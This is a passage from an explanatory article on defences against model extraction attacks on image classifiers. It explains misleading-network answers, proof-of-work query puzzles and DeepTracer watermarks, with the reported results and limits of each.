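where f is the target, g is the misleading network, p is the target's highest class probability and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes α behave almost like a switch. If τ is 0.90, an image with p = 0.91 gets practically the target's own answer, while one with p = 0.89 gets practically the misleading one. The same image always gets the same wrong answer, so repeating a query does not help, as it did with the partly random answers of spiking networks.

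Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this defence lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Their most striking result was on a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, where the surrogate from a Knockoff attack reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, a defence that distorts every answer. But at that setting, the accuracy of the service itself fell from 98.2% to 91.1%, so honest users received wrong answers about five times as often.

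The method did little better than Prediction Poisoning against Jacobian-based augmentation, so its clearest benefit is against attackers who submit unrelated photographs.

The errors it introduces also fall on the images the target finds difficult. A doctor who submits an unclear scan may need a cautious answer, such as 55% for one disease and 45% for another, but could receive a deliberately wrong one. Dziedzic and colleagues add that the owner must choose the unrelated training images without knowing what attackers will send, and that this choice can bias the target. In the 2019 experiments, at least, these images came from different datasets than the attacker's queries.

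### Making each answer cost computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle, based on HashCash, before the service releases an answer. The server sends a short text, and the customer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole text, a fixed-length code computed from it, start with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

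The difficulty depends on how much an account's queries have revealed. To estimate this, the owner trains many classifiers on separate parts of the training data and lets them vote on each query. If they nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about any particular part of the data. If the vote is close, it reveals more. Let n_i be the number of votes for class i, w the winning class and σ the strength of the random noise added to the votes. The cost calculation uses

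½ × Σ erfc( (n_w − n_i) / 2σ )

where the sum covers all classes except w, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its input rises from 0. With two classes, 100 voters and σ = 20, a vote of 90 to 10 gives 0.002, while a vote of 55 to 45 gives 0.36. An account that keeps submitting images on which the voters disagree will therefore face harder puzzles.

In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' estimated cost rose up to seven times as fast as legitimate users'. Dziedzic and colleagues report that their method multiplies an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 and a legitimate user's by up to two. A hundredfold increase corresponds to six to seven extra zero bits.

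An attacker who solves the proof-of-work puzzles gets the same answers as before and can train an equally good surrogate. The puzzles therefore deter only attackers who lack the computing time. They should also have little effect on MixMatch, which needs few labels and uses images from the target's domain. The simulated legitimate users submitted images from that domain too, so the system is unlikely to give the attacker harder puzzles.

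### Watermarks in stolen copies

A watermark doesn't prevent extraction, but it can help the owner prove it afterwards. The owner trains the target to give chosen labels to a set of secret images, then submits these images to a suspected copy. If that model returns the chosen labels much more often than an independent classifier would, it is probably a copy.

Early watermarks used images unrelated to the target's task, such as abstract art. The target learned to give these images chosen labels, but an attacker who submits photographs of animals never sees its response to abstract art, so the surrogate does not learn it. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary images and watermark images of this type activated different parts of the network. It concludes that existing watermarks often disappear when someone steals the model through queries.

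DeepTracer makes watermarks from the task's own images. The owner picks four classes that represent the range of the training data, shrinks one image from each to a quarter of its size and combines the four into a single picture. The owner then labels these pictures with the class that an ordinary classifier would be least likely to give them, which reduces the risk of accusing an innocent developer. During training, an extra loss term pulls the features of images with the same label together, so a surrogate that learns the main task should also learn the watermark.

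The owner then simulates an attack and keeps only the watermark images that get the chosen label from both the target and the simulated copy but not from an independently trained classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the target gave the chosen label to 100% of watermark images, while an ordinary classifier never did. The watermark lowered the target's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, compared with 5.17 for EWE, an earlier method that also tried to tie the watermark to the task. These figures are for the original target, but Yang and colleagues also report that DeepTracer outperforms earlier watermarks on stolen copies across several attacks.

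The owner can check for a watermark only if they can query the suspected copy, which is likely when a thief opens a competing service. An attacker who uses the surrogate privately to craft adversarial examples never has to expose it, so a watermark offers no protection against this kind of reconnaissance.
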